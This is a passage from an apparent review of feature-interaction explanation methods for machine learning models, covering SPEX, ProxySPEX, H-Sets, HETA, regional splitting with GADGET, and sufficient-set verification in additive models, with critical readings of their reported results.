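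The goal of the third experiment was to locate named concepts in pictures that an image generator produces. Averaging each concept's map over many combinations of other concepts raised accuracy on the Pascal VOC photographs from 61 to 80 per cent when there were several concepts per picture. This still produces one map per concept, so the experiment supports the averaging but does not show a benefit from reporting interactions.

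### Sparse and spectral search

A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. Computing the interaction for every pair and triple is infeasible, but a model may use only a few of these interactions. In 2025, Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which searches for the few large interactions without listing the candidates.

SPEX writes the outputs of the masked inputs as a Fourier sum:

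v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|, over all sets T

The term for a set T switches sign whenever a feature in T is added or removed. The four outputs of the running example, 0, 2, 4 and 12, give coefficients of 4.5 for the empty set, −2.5 for x₁, −3.5 for x₂ and 1.5 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is J/4, which is also the smallest error an additive fit with a free constant can achieve.

If only a few coefficients are large, a small number of well-chosen masks is enough to find them. SPEX picks masks that sort the coefficients into groups, then computes the sum of each group from the outputs. When a group contains only one large coefficient, the sign changes in this sum between related masks identify the features in T. The decoding step comes from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal in the same way.

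Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three long-text tasks, measuring how accurately explanations predicted a language model's outputs on masked inputs. SPEX handled about 1,000 features, compared with around 20 for earlier interaction methods, and beat methods that give each feature one score by up to 20 per cent. Of all the experiments in this area, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the interaction terms, because both kinds of explanation predict the same quantity. The result still depends on how well the additive explanations fit, since SHAP and LIME do not minimise the error that the test measures.

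SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs for one explanation. *ProxySPEX*, which Butler and colleagues published later in 2025, needs about a tenth as many. It trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the language model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because the interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a large set of features interacts, its smaller subsets usually have sizeable coefficients too. ProxySPEX again predicted masked outputs about 20 per cent better than additive methods.

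Both methods can fail when their assumption does not hold. XOR has no single-feature coefficients, so a tree that chooses one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first. Sparsity also depends on how the function is written. An AND of 20 features has a single non-zero interaction effect but more than a million Fourier coefficients, all equally small. The XOR of 20 features, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are on, has many non-zero interaction effects but few non-zero Fourier coefficients.

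### Hessian-guided feature sets in images

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to search for groups of interacting pixels. A separate program, Segment Anything, first divides the image into segments. The search starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a segment. H-Sets adds pixels whose mixed derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold, then continues from the strongest of these until the set has 2,000 pixels. It builds five such sets per image and scores each by how steeply the output changes when all its pixels move together.

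The faithfulness test, ROAD, replaces the highest-scored pixels with a noisy interpolation of their surroundings and measures how far accuracy falls. Higher values are better. Each figure is an average over 1,000 correctly classified images. The last two columns use the CUB data set of bird photographs.

| Method | ImageNet, VGG | ImageNet, ResNet | CUB, VGG | CUB, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
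| MoXI, based on Shapley interactions | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| H-Sets with random starting pixels | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

H-Sets had the best score on all eight combinations of data set and network that Mehrotra and colleagues tried, but much of its advantage depends on the starting pixels. With random starting pixels, it scored below plain Integrated Gradients on three of the four CUB networks. The strength of the interactions mattered far less, as the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 when the Hessian threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.8 on one ImageNet network. The threshold may have had little effect on which pixels were chosen, since the sets are filled with the strongest candidates first and stop at 2,000 pixels.

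Mehrotra and colleagues varied the segments, the starting pixels, the threshold and the number of sets, but every version used the Hessian. Attributing the gain to interactions would require testing a version that grows the sets by a different rule, such as adding neighbouring pixels with large gradients, and keeps everything else the same.

The set scores do not isolate interactions either. For the additive model x₁ + x₂, moving both features together changes the output, so the set {x₁, x₂} gets a positive score although its interaction is zero. H-Sets then merges the sets into one heat-map with a single number per pixel, and ROAD evaluates this map. The interactions influence which pixels are highlighted, but the map does not show which pixels interact.

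### Hessian terms in token attribution

*HETA* scores the tokens of a prompt by their influence on the next token. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities:

score of token i = Mᵢ · (β · Sᵢ + γ · Iᵢ)

Mᵢ measures how much attention flows from token i to the position of the prediction. Iᵢ measures how much the predicted distribution changes when token i is masked. Sᵢ is the Hessian term, and β and γ are weights, both 0.5 by default.

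The formula for Sᵢ leaves out every mixed derivative between two tokens, although the Hessian term is supposed to capture interactions that gradients miss. A token enters the model as a list of numbers, and the formula uses only the second derivatives among the numbers of the same token. If the two features of the running example were tokens with one number each, S would be 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and the mixed derivative of 3 would not appear. The appendix derives that the scores are approximately additive by assuming that the derivatives between tokens are negligible.

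HETA's reported results are far ahead of its competitors'. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, its Soft-NC score was 10.3 on a task with long-range word relations, and the best of nine other methods reached 2.05. Soft-NC measures how much the output distribution shifts when tokens are perturbed according to their scores. Pramanik and colleagues also took the method apart, with results averaged over all data sets:

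| Version | Soft-NC |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 9.78 |
| Hessian and masking, without attention flow | 4.31 |
| Attention flow only | 3.12 |
| Hessian only | 2.89 |
| Masking only | 2.23 |

This comparison lacks the most informative version, attention flow and masking without the Hessian. Pramanik and colleagues included that version in another experiment, on four language models. They moved evidence into a text that lacked it and checked whether any of the five highest-scored tokens belonged to that evidence. At least one did in 86 per cent of cases for the full method, 77 per cent without the Hessian and 68 per cent for the best competitor. Curvature therefore accounts for about half of the lead. Since it is curvature within single tokens, none of the lead is evidence for interactions between tokens.

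Other figures need caution. One measure of alignment scales all scores to add up to 1, then subtracts the scores on irrelevant text from the scores on relevant tokens. The result cannot exceed 1, yet HETA's values range from 4.25 to 5.10. The labels for relevant tokens, which came from the language models GPT-4o and GPT-5, are less of a concern. In a check of 200 examples against human experts, 93 per cent of the tokens the models marked were correct.

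The Hessian is also slow to compute. Full HETA took 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. Replacing the Hessian with squared gradients cut this to 240 seconds but lowered agreement with the labels from 0.89 to 0.81.

### Splitting the data into regions

An alternative to adding terms to an explanation is to restrict it to a group of inputs. The credit model subtracts 100 points when an applicant has both of two conditions, so the second condition lowers the score by 100 points among applicants with the first and has no effect among the others. Splitting applicants by the first condition makes the model additive within each group, which removes an interaction that no single list of scores could describe. XOR also becomes additive after one split.

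GADGET, an algorithm that Herbinger and colleagues proposed in 2023, automates the search. It starts from curves that each show how the model's output for one case changes with one feature. If the model is additive, these curves are parallel. GADGET splits the data at the feature and value that make the curves within each part as parallel as possible, then splits each part the same way.

Splitting the inputs into regions shrinks a smooth interaction but does not eliminate it. In the running example, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 2, the interaction contributes 1.00 to the output variance. Splitting at x₁ = 1 reduces its contribution to 0.25 within each half, because x₁ now varies over half the range. Splitting both features at 1 reduces it to 0.06 within each quarter, but requires four explanations instead of one.

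The number of regions can grow quickly. If five separate pairs of features each behave like the credit penalty, it takes 2⁵ = 32 regions to make the model additive within every region, whereas an interaction list needs five extra numbers. Giving each feature its own set of regions avoids this growth but makes the explanation less unified.

Regional scores can also be used only for changes that keep an applicant in the same region. If an applicant has both conditions, removing the first moves them into the other group, where a different list of scores applies. Combining the two lists gives the correct effect of that change, and the difference between them is the interaction.

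### Models with explicit interactions

A model can also be designed to have few interactions. A *neural additive model* is a sum of small neural networks, each of which takes one feature as input. Adding networks that take two or three features allows interactions, which appear explicitly in the model's formula. Each component can be plotted or evaluated on its own, so nothing has to be estimated afterwards.

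In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) examine how such interactions affect another kind of explanation. A set of features is *provably sufficient* if fixing them at their current values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take within a given distance. The smallest such set is a short, exact statement about the model. Checking a candidate set uses a *verifier*, a program that proves whether a network's decision can change within a region of inputs. Even one check is a hard problem, so the number of verifier queries is a natural measure of the computation required.

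In a purely additive model, the number of queries grows only linearly. Say a model approves any score above 0, an applicant scores 3, and the four features could lower the score by at most 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 2 if they varied. Because these losses add up, the search can release the features with the smallest losses first. Releasing the first three lowers the score by at most 2.7, which keeps it above 0, so fixing the fourth feature is enough to guarantee approval.

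This procedure fails when features interact. In an OR of two features that are both on, releasing either one alone doesn't change the decision, but releasing both can reverse it. Refaeli and colleagues prove that with interactions of some constant order, finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted neural networks. A problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ is to decide whether something exists that works in every case, here a set of features that guarantees the decision for all values of the others. The verifier can check whether a given set does this, but the search over sets remains, and under standard assumptions it takes exponentially many queries in the worst case. The theorem does not specify the constant, so it leaves open whether pairwise interactions alone make the problem this hard.

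Refaeli and colleagues also find two settings in which a linear number of rounds is again enough. The first uses a stricter test than sufficiency, in which a released feature can take different values in different components of the model. Suppose x₂ appears in two components, which output −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ is 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so x₂ is harmless. Under the stricter test, however, x₂ can be 0 in the first component and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4, so the set fails. The losses of the components now add up, which makes the search tractable, but the resulting sets can be larger than necessary.

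The second setting restricts the model to one whose features fall into small groups and interact only within their group. The losses of the groups then add up exactly, and the search finds the smallest set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both versions on nine tabular data sets, using models with terms for single features and pairs of features. The baselines used the same verifier but released features one at a time, in a fixed order or by sensitivity, which guarantees only that no further feature can be dropped. The stricter test gave the smallest sets on average for four data sets and was fastest on eight. On census data about income, it took 63 seconds per explanation and kept 26 per cent of the features, compared with about 2,200 seconds and 45 per cent for the better baseline.

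Grouped interactions gave the smallest feature sets on all nine data sets, though sometimes by a negligible margin. The average size fell from 55 to 21 per cent of the features for home-equity loans, but only from 15.8 to 15.7 per cent for California house prices. Restricting interactions to groups lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with models that allowed every pair. On the bicycle-rental data, allowing interactions among up to four features raised accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930, but the search no longer finished for every input.

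All methods explained the same models with the same verifier, so these gains can be credited to how the search uses the structure of the interactions. They apply to models built in this form, but not to language models or image classifiers, which have no such list of components.

### Whether people can read the result

The usual objection to interaction explanations is that people cannot use them. Twenty features have 190 pairs, and even an expert would struggle to keep 190 numbers in mind. Baniecki and colleagues concede that higher-order effects increase the cognitive burden on users.

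User studies support the premise that an explanation's length matters. In a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants were better at anticipating a linear model's predictions of apartment prices when they saw a model with two features than when they saw one with eight. Showing participants the model's internals also made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, probably because they had too much to look at. Both models were additive, so the results are evidence against long lists of any kind, including a list of 20 attributions. The study did not compare scores that average over an interaction with scores that show it.

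A better comparison would give two groups of people the same model, one group with additive scores and the other with a few interactions added, and ask both to predict what happens when certain features are removed. It is unclear which group would predict better. For the two-year-old passenger on the *Titanic*, additive scores for age and class must be wrong by at least 18 percentage points for at least one combination of the two features, and one extra number for their interaction would correct this. But people might ignore that number, or add it when only one of the two features is present.

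The objection is strongest against complete tables, which few applications need. SPEX returns only the largest coefficients. With meta-attributions, a user can start from a single surprising score and look up the 19 contributions to it instead of all 190 pairs. A sufficient set contains no interaction scores, but its guarantee takes every interaction into account. A shortened list should come with its remaining error, measured on masked inputs not used for fitting. Otherwise, as with an additive explanation, readers cannot tell how much the missing interactions matter.
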